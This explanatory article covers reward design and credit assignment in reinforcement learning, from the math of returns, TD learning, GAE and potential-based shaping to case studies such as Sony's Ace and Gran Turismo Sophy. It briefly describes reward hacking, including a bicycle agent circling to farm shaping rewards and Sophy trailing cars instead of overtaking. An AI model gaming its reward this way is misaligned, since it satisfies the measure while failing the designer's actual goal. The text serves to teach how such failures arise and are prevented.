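# Reward design and credit assignment in reinforcement learning

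## Rewards, returns and the problem of credit assignment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward over time. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play Go and video games, steer stratospheric balloons and control robots. More recently, they have used it as a stage in training language models.

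Reward design means deciding what to reward the agent for. Credit assignment is the algorithm's problem of working out which of the agent's actions led to a reward that may arrive hundreds of steps later. The two are linked because the designer can make credit assignment easier by rewarding progress along the way, though this sometimes trains the agent to do the wrong thing.

### The basic terms

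In a simple example, an agent starts at one end of a corridor, where it can take or skip a key. It then walks 20 steps to a door at the other end. Each step gives a reward of +1 or -1 with equal probability, whether or not the agent has the key. When the agent reaches the door on the twentieth step, it receives an extra reward of 1 if it has the key. This example simplifies the key-to-door task in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018), which used a simulated first-person world with apples to collect instead of random rewards.

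A state $s$ describes everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here includes the agent's position and whether it holds the key. An action $a$ is a choice available to the agent in that state. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's probability of choosing each action in each state. An episode is a run from start to finish, and a rollout is one run of a policy from a given starting point. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard formal framework, the Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor.

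The return is the sum of the rewards from step $t$ to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each additional step of delay. Distant rewards count in full when $\gamma = 1$, and only the next reward counts when $\gamma = 0$.

The value function is the return to expect from a state under a given policy, and the action-value function is the return to expect after a particular action in that state, with the policy in charge from then on:

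$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$$

Their difference is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose the agent takes the key half the time and rewards are not discounted. The coin flips average to zero, so taking the key has an action value of 1, skipping it has an action value of 0, and the starting state has a value of 0.5. The advantage is therefore +0.5 for taking the key and -0.5 for skipping it. These two numbers would be enough to solve the task, but they are hard to estimate.

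The task metric is the measure of success that the designer cares about, here how often the door opens, and it may differ from the reward used in training. Rewards can be sparse or dense. A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere, such as a 1 for success at the end, while a dense reward gives informative feedback at most steps. A reward can be nonzero at every step and still not be informative. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a grid world where the agent gets +10 for entering the goal square and -1 for entering any other. Until the agent has found the goal, every move earns the same -1, so none looks better than another. The corridor is worse, since its steady stream of rewards is pure noise.

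### Minsky's question

Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, posed the credit assignment problem for programs that play chess or checkers. Such a program has a definite criterion of success, because it wins or loses, but each win results from a vast number of internal decisions. The problem is how to divide the credit for the win among those decisions.

The obvious way to assign credit is to divide it equally, so that each decision in a game of a million decisions receives a millionth of the credit. Minsky accepted that this works when the decisions are sufficiently independent, but he thought that machines built on this principle would be weak problem solvers. His example was a system by Friedberg that generated random programs of 64 instructions and, whenever a program worked, made its individual instructions more likely to appear again. Even on extremely simple problems,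 the system took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky concluded that credit has to go to groups of instructions rather than single ones, because an instruction does its work only as part of a routine.

He agreed with Allen Newell, who doubted that a win, loss or draw alone contains enough information for learning in the available time, and who wanted the learner to break the problem into subgoals and reinforce each one as it succeeds. Hand-written rewards for intermediate progress follow that advice. Most of the field's standard algorithms instead try to spread the final reward backwards automatically.

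### How standard algorithms spread a delayed reward

The most direct method waits until the episode is over and credits each action with the whole return that followed it. This is the Monte Carlo approach. In a policy-gradient algorithm, which nudges the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that should raise the expected return, the update is

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

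Each action becomes more likely in proportion to the return that follows it. The resulting gradient estimate is unbiased, meaning that it points in the right direction when averaged over enough episodes. However, it has high variance, so it differs widely from one episode to the next.

In the corridor, each coin flip has a variance of 1, so the 20 flips together have a variance of 20 and a standard deviation of about 4.5, while the key adds only 1 to the return. If we compare the average return of $n$ episodes with the key and $n$ without, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{20/n + 20/n}$. The key's effect reaches two standard errors at $n = 160$, where chance would still give the comparison the wrong sign about 2% of the time. An agent that takes the key in one episode in a hundred needs about 8,000 episodes in total for the same precision. The number of episodes needed grows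 with the square of the noise's standard deviation, so if each step's reward were +5 or -5, the 160 would become 4,000.

The usual remedy for variance is to subtract a baseline, a prediction of the return, so that the algorithm reinforces only what exceeded expectations. It does little here, because no prediction made at the start can anticipate the coin flips. Hung and colleagues derive the general relation for tasks with an early action, an unrelated middle stretch and a late payoff. Without discounting, the signal-to-noise ratio of the update that concerns the early action is approximately

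$$\text{SNR} \approx \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}\big[\sum_{t \in \text{middle}} r_t\big]\, C(\theta) + \mathrm{Var}[\Delta\theta \mid \text{no middle}]}$$

where $C(\theta)$ does not depend on the rewards. Once the rewards of the middle stretch vary a lot, their variance dominates the denominator. Averaging over a larger batch of episodes raises the ratio in proportion to the size of the batch, and the bill for data rises with it.

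Their experiments separate the effect of this noise from the effect of delay. In one task the agent had to seek out a coloured square in a small maze, spend 30 seconds collecting apples, and then pick the matching square from a line-up. When the apples gave no reward, agents with a discount factor close enough to 1 learned to look for the square despite the delay. When each apple was worth five points and the apple rewards had a variance of 630, none of the conventional agents learned to do so. On key-to-door itself, undiscounted agents with an ordinary recurrent network learned to fetch the key when the apple rewards varied little, and did steadily worse as the variance grew. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) also concludes, from its own version of the task, that a long delay is only part of the problem and that unrelated rewards during the delay are the real challenge.

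**Discounting** is the cheapest way to quieten the estimate, since it shrinks the contribution of everything far away. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, treat $\gamma$ purely as a tool of this sort, to use even when the designer cares about the undiscounted total. They describe what it cuts off with a response function,

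$$\chi(l; s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l} \mid s_t, a_t] - \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l} \mid s_t]$$

which is the change that an action makes to the expected reward $l$ steps later. Discounting does little harm if this response dies out within about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. In the corridor the response to taking the key is zero at every step until the twentieth, where it jumps to 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.97$ the nominal horizon is 33 steps, comfortably longer than the walk, and still the door's reward shrinks to $0.97^{20}$, or about 0.54. The coin flips shrink too, but less, because most of them lie closer to the key than the door does: their standard deviation falls only from 4.5 to about 3.3. The comparison that took 160 episodes per choice now takes about 300. Discounting has lowered the variance and made the key harder to detect.

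**Temporal-difference learning** avoids waiting for the end of the episode. After every step it compares the value it had estimated for the old state with the reward just received plus the estimated value of the new state, and it moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the new figure:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\, \delta_t$$

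Researchers call this bootstrapping because it updates one estimate using another. Each update uses only one reward, so the variance is low. But the update is biased when $V(s_{t+1})$ is wrong, as it is for nearly all states early in training.

With one-step updates, value travels backwards one step per episode. The first time the agent reaches the door with the key, only the value of the last position changes. The next time, the value of the position before it changes by a fraction of that amount. The value of the choice at the start first changes in the twenty-first episode with the key, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ it changes by only $10^{-21}$. On average, the estimate reaches half its correct value after roughly 200 such episodes.

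*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves a harsher general result, that the number of updates needed to correct this bias grows exponentially with the number of delay steps. In practice, the slowdown depends on the step size. With a fixed $\alpha$, the wait in the corridor grows roughly in proportion to the corridor's length. If the algorithm instead keeps plain averages, so that the $n$th sample has a weight of $1/n$, it takes hundreds of millions of episodes to reach the halfway point. Bootstrapping doesn't remove the noise from the coin flips either. An algorithm that stores a separate value for each position, with and without the key, has to average out the flips at every position, and the errors add up to at least the uncertainty of the whole-episode comparison.

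**Eligibility traces** are intermediate between these two methods. Each state has a marker that jumps when the agent visits it and then decays by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ per step, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. When a prediction error $\delta_t$ occurs, the algorithm updates all recently visited states at once, each in proportion to its marker. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives one-step learning and $\lambda = 1$ gives whole-episode returns, with bias falling and variance rising in between. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and no discounting in the corridor, the marker at the key is still $0.9^{20}$, about 0.12, when the agent reaches the door, so 12% of the door's reward gets back to the choice in the first episode. The coin flips also get back to it, the earliest of them at almost full strength. In that episode the key's signal is 0.12 against noise of about 2, a worse ratio than the plain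 return's 1 against 4.5.

**Generalised advantage estimation**, the method of Schulman and colleagues, applies the same idea to the advantage, which is what a policy-gradient algorithm needs in place of $G_t$:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate is the single prediction error $\delta_t$, which has low variance but is biased whenever the value function is inaccurate. At $\lambda = 1$ the sum collapses to the discounted return minus $V(s_t)$, which has high variance but adds no bias, however poor the value function. Setting $\gamma < 1$ biases the estimate of the undiscounted objective even when the value function is perfect, while $\lambda < 1$ adds bias only when the value function is inaccurate. "High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" argues that bias is more dangerous than variance, because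 more data reduces variance, whereas a biased estimate can lead the policy to a poor solution however much data there is.

The method works well in the corridor if the value function is accurate. A learner with the correct values gets an error of $0 + 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ when it takes the key. This error is exactly the advantage, and the coin flips do not affect it. The learner still needs a way to obtain an accurate value function.

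Intermediate settings did best in the experiments. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, with $\gamma = 0.99$, learning was fastest for $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 0.98. For a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk, the best results came with $\gamma$ between 0.99 and 0.995 and $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.96$, the weights fade over about 20 steps, or a fifth of a second of simulated walking. That was enough because the reward was dense, with the robot rewarded for forward speed at every step. The results are good evidence for the method on tasks of that kind, but little evidence about tasks with long-delayed rewards, such as the key and door example.

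### What makes credit hard

All the methods so far that look back less than a full episode give an action more credit the closer it is in time to a reward. Pignatelli and colleagues call this a heuristic that stands in for causation, perhaps reasonable once the policy is good but misleading early in training. An untrained agent may pick up the key and then wander through hundreds of irrelevant moves before it happens on the goal. Those moves get more of the credit than picking up the key because they are nearer to the reward.

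Their survey defines credit as the influence of an action on an outcome, and writes the many measures of it, including the action value and the advantage, as a function $K(c, a, g)$ of a context, an action and a goal. Credit in this sense differs from optimality. If the agent in the corridor could lead with its left or its right foot on each step, either choice would belong to an optimal policy, but neither would help open the door. An agent can thus behave perfectly without having the credit right, which may matter little until the task changes. As a measure of credit, causal influence would hold up best when circumstances change, but it is hard to extract from observed associations. Action values are easier to learn but contain little beyond what the present task requires.

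The survey attributes the difficulty of credit assignment to three properties of the task. One is depth, the number of steps between an influential action and its outcome. The outcome may come late because it also depends on further correct actions, as when an agent that has picked up a key must still carry it to the door and open it. It may also come late when nothing in between affects it, and the learner's only problem is then to ignore the intervening steps.

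Another is density. The literature often runs delayed and sparse rewards together, and the survey pulls them apart: an action can affect outcomes very often and always with a delay, or it can almost never affect them at all. Low density has two sources, an environment so random that actions hardly change what follows, and a goal that only a few states or a specific sequence of actions can reach. Formally, a task is $\varepsilon$-information-sparse if

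$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( P(G \mid s,a) \,\Vert\, P(G \mid s) \big) \big] \le \varepsilon$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, so the left-hand side is the most that knowing the action can change the forecast of the return, on average, under any policy. When it is close to zero, the return provides almost no information for assigning credit to actions.

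The last is breadth, the number of different routes to the same outcome. If ten keys in the corridor all opened the door, skipping any one of them would make no difference, and no single decision would deserve much credit. Breadth makes success more likely but credit harder to estimate. Common algorithms stop exploring once they have found a few good routes, so their estimates for all the other actions stay poor. Because an advantage compares an action with the average action, errors in those estimates make it inaccurate too.

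In experiments, poor credit assignment is easy to confuse with poor exploration, the search for states and actions that the agent has not yet tried. According to the survey, exploration has to produce some episodes in which the agent fetches the key and opens the door, even if by luck. If the agent still fails to learn from those episodes once they are in its stored experience, the problem is credit assignment. There is evidence that this problem is common, because training the agent more often on its rare successes, without finding new ones, markedly improves results. The minimum number of successes a given method needs would be a fair measure of the method's quality, but it is still an open question.

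### Three jobs for one reward

These difficulties explain the temptation to write a richer reward. A single reward function often does three jobs:

- It states the task, by paying for what the designer wants.
- It steers exploration, by drawing the agent towards states it would seldom reach by chance.
- It assigns credit, by paying for the actions that matter at the moment the agent takes them.

In the corridor, the reward of 1 at the door only defines the task. It is an outcome reward, given only for the final result. Suppose the agent also receives a process reward, one for an intermediate step, of 1 for picking up the key. With whole-episode returns, the gap between taking and skipping the key grows from 1 to 2, and the number of episodes per choice falls from 160 to 40. With one-step updates, the change is far greater. The process reward arrives with the action, before any coin flip,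 so the estimate for taking the key starts to rise in the first episode in which the agent takes it, regardless of the 20-step delay and the discount.

The new reward helps with credit assignment. It doesn't help exploration, which isn't a problem in the corridor because the agent comes across the key in every episode. If the key were in the far corner of a warehouse, the same reward would be almost useless, because an agent that never touches the key never receives it. The designer would then have to reward the agent for getting closer to the key. A practitioner who reports that a dense reward "helped" may mean that it improved credit assignment or that it improved exploration, and each would need a different substitute if the reward were later removed.

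The extra reward for taking the key also changes the task. Suppose that carrying the key incurs penalties totaling 1.5. The door's reward of 1 does not offset them, so the right policy is to leave the key. With the extra reward, taking the key nets 0.5, so the agent learns to take it because the designer wrongly decided in advance that doing so deserved credit.

Reward shaping adds rewards to the task's own reward to speed up learning. Ibrahim and colleagues write that this feedback must be informative enough to learn from, yet sparse enough to rule out trivial solutions. Otherwise, the result may be reward hacking, in which the agent earns high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Designers can avoid changing the best policy by using a potential function, which gives each state a score, and basing the added rewards on changes in that score. Return redistribution methods instead try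 to learn from data how much an earlier action, such as picking up a key, contributed to the return, so the designer doesn't have to write a reward for it by hand. Many working systems have used neither approach and have simply added a reward for the earlier action.

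## Hand-designed rewards in working systems

The field's standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (second edition, 2018), advises against rewards of this kind. Sutton and Barto write that the reward should convey what the agent is to achieve, not how to achieve it. In their example, a chess program should earn reward only for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre, because it might otherwise learn to take pieces and lose the game. They suggest building knowledge of good play into the initial policy or value function, though engineers often put it in the reward.

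### Ace, a table tennis robot

*Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players with an Autonomous Robot* (Duerr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) presented Ace, a Sony AI robot that plays under official competition rules. Its cameras measure the ball's position and spin, and a policy trained in simulation chooses a new arm movement every 32 milliseconds.

Each training episode begins with an incoming ball. The robot can miss it, hit it without returning it, or return it, and each outcome has its own reward terms. The engineers trained ten policies for rallies and gave them different mixtures of these terms:

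| Outcome | What the term rewards or penalises | Policies | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | Racket passing close to the ball | 10 | Steers exploration |
| Failed return | Touching the ball at all (a fixed 1) | 10 | Steers exploration |
| Failed return | Ball passing close to the table's edge | 9 | Steers exploration |
| Return | Returning the ball (a fixed 3) | 9 | States the task |
| Any hit | Penalty for a racket that rotates fast at contact | 9 | States a side condition |
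| Return | Speed of the ball on landing | 8 | States the task |
| Return | Crossing the net near a chosen height | 4 | States the task |
| Return | Landing near a requested spot across the table's width | 3 | States the task |
| Return | Topspin or backspin | 7 | States the task |
| Return | Sidespin | 1 | States the task |
| Return | Low bounce | 1 | States the task |
| Return | Robustness to small errors in the shot | 1 | States a side condition |

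A reward only for returning the ball would be nearly useless at first, because an untrained arm almost never does so. With the near-miss term, a swing that passes 10 centimetres from the ball earns more than one that passes a metre away, so the policy can improve before the arm makes contact. The table-distance term does the same for shots that go into the net or off the end. The team still needed other help with exploration. A separate controller generated the first 200,000 steps of experience, and the training program kept near misses, hits, returns and strong shots in separate stores so that it could go back to them.

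Credit assignment within a single shot is fairly easy. Half a second of ball flight contains about 16 decisions, and with Ace's discount factor of 0.99, a reward at the end is still worth 85% of its full value at the start. The delay still seems to matter a little. When the engineers doubled the number of decisions per second, the robot returned fewer balls, which they attribute to the longer horizon and greater need for exploration.

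The harder credit assignment problem in table tennis is working out which shot in a rally won the point. The engineers avoided it by using no reward term that depends on who wins. They instead rewarded speed, placement and spin, because these make a ball hard to return.

The ten policies have six different reward functions between them. Three policies share an adjustable one, with weights that the policy receives as inputs. A weight $w_p$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the placement term, and a weight $w_s$ between -1 and 1 multiplies the spin term, so that a positive value asks for topspin and a negative one for backspin. The spin weight also sets how much speed counts:

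$$\eta(w_s) = \sigma\big(T(w_s + \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $T$ sets how sharply it rises. The speed term has weight $\eta$ and the net-height term has weight $1-\eta$. A policy therefore learns to hit hard when topspin is requested and to play slower shots that stay low over the net when heavy backspin is requested. Of the other seven policies, two add only speed to the basic terms, two add speed and topspin, one adds speed and sidespin, and one adds backspin and net height. The last combines backspin with a low bounce and robustness, and drops the fixed reward for a return.

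The weights had the intended effect. In matches against elite players, shots mostly carried the topspin or backspin the system requested, and the ball landed closer to the target when the placement weight was high. The team handled the question of whether such shots win points outside the reward. During a match, another program chose the policy or the kind of shot, sometimes by a rule based on the incoming spin and sometimes with a model that predicted the chance of winning the point.

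In April 2025 Ace won three of its five matches against elite players, according to Sony AI (2026). It lost both matches against professionals but took one game from them, as Nature Asia's *ロボット工学:卓球ロボットが鮮やかなプレーを披露* (2026) reports. In December 2025 it beat one of two professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that from February to April 2026 Ace played eight professionals with current or recent world rankings and won at least one match against seven of them. They included Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the world in women's singles, and Miu Hirano, who had once ranked fifth. Five of the nine sessions were internal assessments without external umpires.

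By then a single network with nine selectable skills had replaced the bank of policies, and the engineers had added another reward term. Stronger opponents left the robot less time to react, so the new term rewarded it for getting into position early. The term increases with the arm's dexterity at the moment of the hit and with the time between bounce and hit, and it decreases the more the robot's base moves in that interval. Sutton and Barto advise against rewards like this, which specify how to play. Hirano's description of her opponent fits the term well. She said the robot moved ahead quickly, stopped, and only then hit the ball.

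How much the new term contributed to the improvement is unknown, because the team also enlarged the networks, fitted stronger motors and improved the simulation. In ablation experiments on the 2025 version, the engineers changed one feature at a time to test timing, sensing and simulated disturbances, but not the reward.

### A racing reward built up by correction

An earlier Sony AI project provides better evidence about individual reward terms. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) trained an agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, to race cars against leading players of the video game. Its main reward was progress, $l' - l$, where $l$ and $l'$ are the car's distances along the track's centre line before and after a step.

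Sophy made ten decisions a second with a discount factor of 0.9896, which gives a nominal horizon of about 96 steps, or just under 10 seconds. A lap of the Maggiore track takes about 114 seconds, so at the start of a lap, a reward given only at the finish line would be discounted to less than a hundred-thousandth of its value. The progress reward credits each bit of good driving almost at once. It also closely matches the goal of a time trial, because the car that covers the most track in a fixed time is the fastest. Sophy learned to get round the track in a few hours and was faster than 95% of the human players in a reference set within a day or two. It needed another nine days or more to cut the last tenths of a second from its lap time.

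Progress along the centre line also rewards cutting corners. The team therefore withheld the progress reward whenever the car was off the course and added a penalty,

$$R_{\text{off}} = -(\text{time off course during the step}) \times (\text{speed})^2$$

In tests without this penalty, the agent left the course more often and drove slower laps. Similar penalties covered contact with walls and slipping tyres.

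In races against other cars, Sophy learned to follow a car ahead that was fast enough and collect progress rewards rather than risk a collision by overtaking. This is a mild version of the failure in Sutton and Barto's chess example, since the agent earned high rewards without trying to win. Wurman and colleagues added a bonus for each metre gained on a nearby opponent and an equal penalty for each metre lost. Because the bonus and penalty cancel, the agent cannot earn extra reward by letting a car past and overtaking it again. Removing the bonus lowered the team's score in test races.

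Sportsmanship was the hardest thing to specify in the reward. Human stewards decide who is to blame for a collision, and their judgements depend on context. The engineers tried to model blame in the reward, but stewards and test drivers found the agents much too aggressive. The engineers then settled on a penalty for any collision, whoever caused it, with further penalties for running into the car in front. On the fastest track, a larger general penalty made the agent timid, so they added a separate one for collisions that looked unsporting. When they removed parts of the collision penalties in tests, the agent became notably more aggressive.

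The human team won the first event, in July 2021, by 86 points to 70. The engineers then enlarged the network, improved the training and adjusted some of the rewards, and Sophy won the October rematch 104 to 52.

### Walking humanoids

Rewards for walking robots have often been longer still. According to Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, they traditionally had 20 or more terms, including detailed prescriptions for posture and foot placement. Tuning so many weights is hard, and the resulting training is often brittle. Their own recipe uses fewer than ten terms:

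- rewards for matching the commanded walking speed and turning rate
- a reward for lifting the swinging foot to a suitable height
- a penalty for straying far from a default pose
- penalties for feet that cross or do not point in parallel directions
- a reward for every step on which the robot has not fallen
- penalties for a torso that leans away from upright
- a penalty for abrupt changes in the motor commands.

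The speed and turning terms define the task and, according to the researchers, contribute most to learning to walk. The foot-height term directly guides how the robot walks. The reward for staying up gives credit for balance at every time step, and the penalty on abrupt commands adds a secondary requirement. The penalties start small and grow as the robot learns to stay up for longer, which makes early exploration easier. Training takes 15 minutes with thousands of simulated robots running in parallel on one graphics card, and the policies work on two models of real humanoid robots.

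A discount factor of 0.97 worked well for walking. As in the corridor example, this gives a nominal horizon of about 33 steps. A robot that earned a reward of 1 at every step forever would have a return of

$$1 + 0.97 + 0.97^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.97} \approx 33.3$$

which is what it would get from about 33 undiscounted steps. The horizon is gradual, since a reward 33 steps away still counts for 37% of its value and the first 33 steps hold about 63% of the total weight. At 50 decisions a second, a common rate for such robots, 33 steps is two-thirds of a second. That is long enough to learn that a badly placed foot leads to a stumble, provided the reward registers the stumble. For following recorded human movements, a harder task, 0.99 worked better.

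Long rewards are still used alongside short ones. *SSR* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 22 weighted terms to train a humanoid to climb stairs, mount platforms 45 centimetres high and cross gaps 90 centimetres wide. This task is harder than walking over rough ground, which may partly explain the larger number of terms. About half of the terms deal with smooth movement, the limits of the joints and motors, and how the feet meet the ground.

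One of the terms is a clear case of a reward that assigns credit. A foot that lands on the edge of a stair may slip, but the mistake happened earlier, while the foot was in the air. The researchers measure the fraction of the sole that would lack support, $\tilde\rho$, and add the reward

$$r^f = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\tilde\rho_{\text{left}} + \tilde\rho_{\text{right}})^2}{0.0625}\right)$$

$\tilde\rho$ is computed from the actual contact for a foot on the ground, and from a learned prediction of where the foot will land for a swinging one. If one foot is predicted to land with a quarter of its sole over the edge, the reward drops immediately from 1 to 0.37, while the policy can still correct the swing. A comparison version applied the same term only after contact. That version and the one with no foothold term had the largest drops in success of all the variants, which is good evidence that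 the timing of the reward mattered as well as its content.

### When one measurement is enough

Some dense rewards follow Sutton and Barto's advice. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for DIII-D, a tokamak (a ring-shaped fusion device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields). The reward is 1 when the plasma has the target shape and falls towards 0 as the shape departs from it. The designer does not need to specify how the magnets should produce the shape, because the simulation can measure the error at every step. On the real machine, the controller set the commands for 18 magnet coils 4,000 times a second. Later versions kept the plasma's outline within 1.5 centimetres of the target and its centre within 1 centimetre.

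Even when a reward depends on a single error, the designer must choose how the reward changes with that error. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) identifies the difficulty as finding a reward that is both learnable and leads to accurate control, and proposes reward shaping as a remedy. The speed term that Yu and colleagues use for their humanoid, $\exp(-\text{error}^2/0.25)$, shows the conflict. An error of 1 metre per second gives a reward of 0.02 and an error of 0.1 gives 0.96, so eliminating the last 0.1 adds only 0.04. A steeper curve would reward precision more, but a robot that was far off would get almost no signal.

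In one laboratory task, researchers compared a dense reward directly with a sparse one. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to rotate a crystal until one of its axes of symmetry lined up with an X-ray beam, using only images of the diffraction pattern. The dense reward at step $t$ was

$$R_t = \frac{100\,(d_{t-1} - d_t)}{d_0\sqrt{t}}$$

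where $d_t$ is the remaining angle to the nearest target and $d_0$ is the angle at the start. Progress earns reward, early progress earns more, and reaching the target within 50 steps adds 100. The sparse version gave -1 for every step and the same 100 at the end.

The agent learned more slowly with the sparse reward but performed just as well by the end of training. The comparison used a cubic crystal, which has several equivalent targets. No orientation is more than about 55 degrees from the nearest cube axis, and the agent could turn the crystal by up to 10 degrees about each of two axes per step. Random movements would therefore reach a target fairly often, giving the agent plenty of successes to learn from. A robot that must cross a flight of stairs or return a fast serve would rarely succeed by chance at the start of training.

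### Why engineers keep writing rewards

The designer's goal often includes more than passing a success check. A robot that stamped and jerked its way across a room would still pass a check that it had crossed. Designers want cars to race without ramming others and robots to walk without wearing out their motors, so rewarding these things does not break Sutton and Barto's rule that a reward should specify what to achieve. The rule applies more directly to the rewards for near misses in table tennis, foot height in walking and getting into position early. Designers include these because the agent would otherwise learn too slowly, or might never find a success to learn from.

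Hand-written rewards also take very little compute. Yu and colleagues trained 4,096 simulated robots at once, for 24 steps in each of about 20,000 rounds, or about two billion steps in total. Each step needs a reward, which a few lines of arithmetic can compute on the same graphics card as the simulation. No human could judge two billion steps, and running a large reward model on each would take much more time and compute. The simulator also provides exact measurements that the real robot may not have, such as the distance from racket to ball or the shape of the ground under a foot. The reward can use these measurements because it is needed only during training.

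Engineers can also read and edit the code. When Sophy stayed behind a fast opponent, the team could see that the reward had no term for overtaking and could add one. Quick training makes such repairs practical. Seo and colleagues describe a cycle in which engineers train a policy, try it on the robot, find an error in the simulation, correct it and train again. At 15 minutes per round, they can do this many times a day.

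Hand-designed rewards become less convenient as engineers add terms, because the weights interact. Trying three values for each weight means testing 6,561 combinations for 8 weights and about 3.5 billion for 20. Engineers can sometimes avoid adding a term by enforcing the requirement outside the reward. Ace's policy, for example, only proposes where the arm should go next. A separate optimiser computes a smooth path that respects the joint limits, and another program checks the path for collisions, so the reward needs no terms for smoothness, joint limits or collisions.

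## Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Rewarding an agent for progress towards a goal can teach it never to reach the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting rewards on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and incurring no penalty on the way back.

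Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal beyond the last. Each move earns -1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for every forward move, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 - 1 = 1. Without discounting or a time limit, an agent that repeats these two moves will eventually earn more than the 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every backward move, the two moves together earn -2, as they did before the designer added anything.

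### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this repair. The designer chooses any potential function $\Phi$ and adds the following reward to every move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The theorem states that a policy is optimal with this added reward if and only if it is optimal without it. To prove it, add up the discounted shaping rewards along any path:

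$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state along the way appears twice, added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. $F$ multiplies the arrival term by an extra $\gamma$, so both terms have the same discount and cancel. In a task that never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero if $\gamma < 1$ and the potential is bounded. In a task that ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and it depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change.

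It follows that $V'^\pi = V^\pi - \Phi$ and $Q'^\pi = Q^\pi - \Phi$ for every policy, where the prime marks the shaped task. The advantage therefore does not change, so shaping can help only if it lets the algorithm estimate the advantages faster.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward does not have this form, it changes the best policy for some environment and some task reward. For a designer who knows nothing about the environment, the only other safe change is therefore to multiply all rewards by a positive constant. Other bonuses can still be safe in particular tasks. In the corridor, a plain bonus of 1 for taking the key did not change the best policy until carrying the key incurred a penalty. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens the converse by showing that it holds even if the added reward only has to be safe in a much smaller set of environments.

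### The key and the door again

Suppose that $\Phi = 1$ while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, including after the episode has ended. An agent that skips the key receives no shaping rewards. An agent that takes it receives these:

| Moment | Task reward | $F$ with $\gamma = 1$ | $F$ with $\gamma = 0.97$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the key | 0 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Each of the first 19 steps | Coin flip | 0 | -0.03 |
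| Last step, to the door | Coin flip + 1 | -1 | -1 |

The discounted total is zero in both columns. Without discounting, the shaping moves the door's reward to the moment the agent takes the key, as return redistribution methods also try to do. If carrying the key incurs penalties totalling 1.5, taking it loses 0.5 overall, so the best policy is still to leave it.

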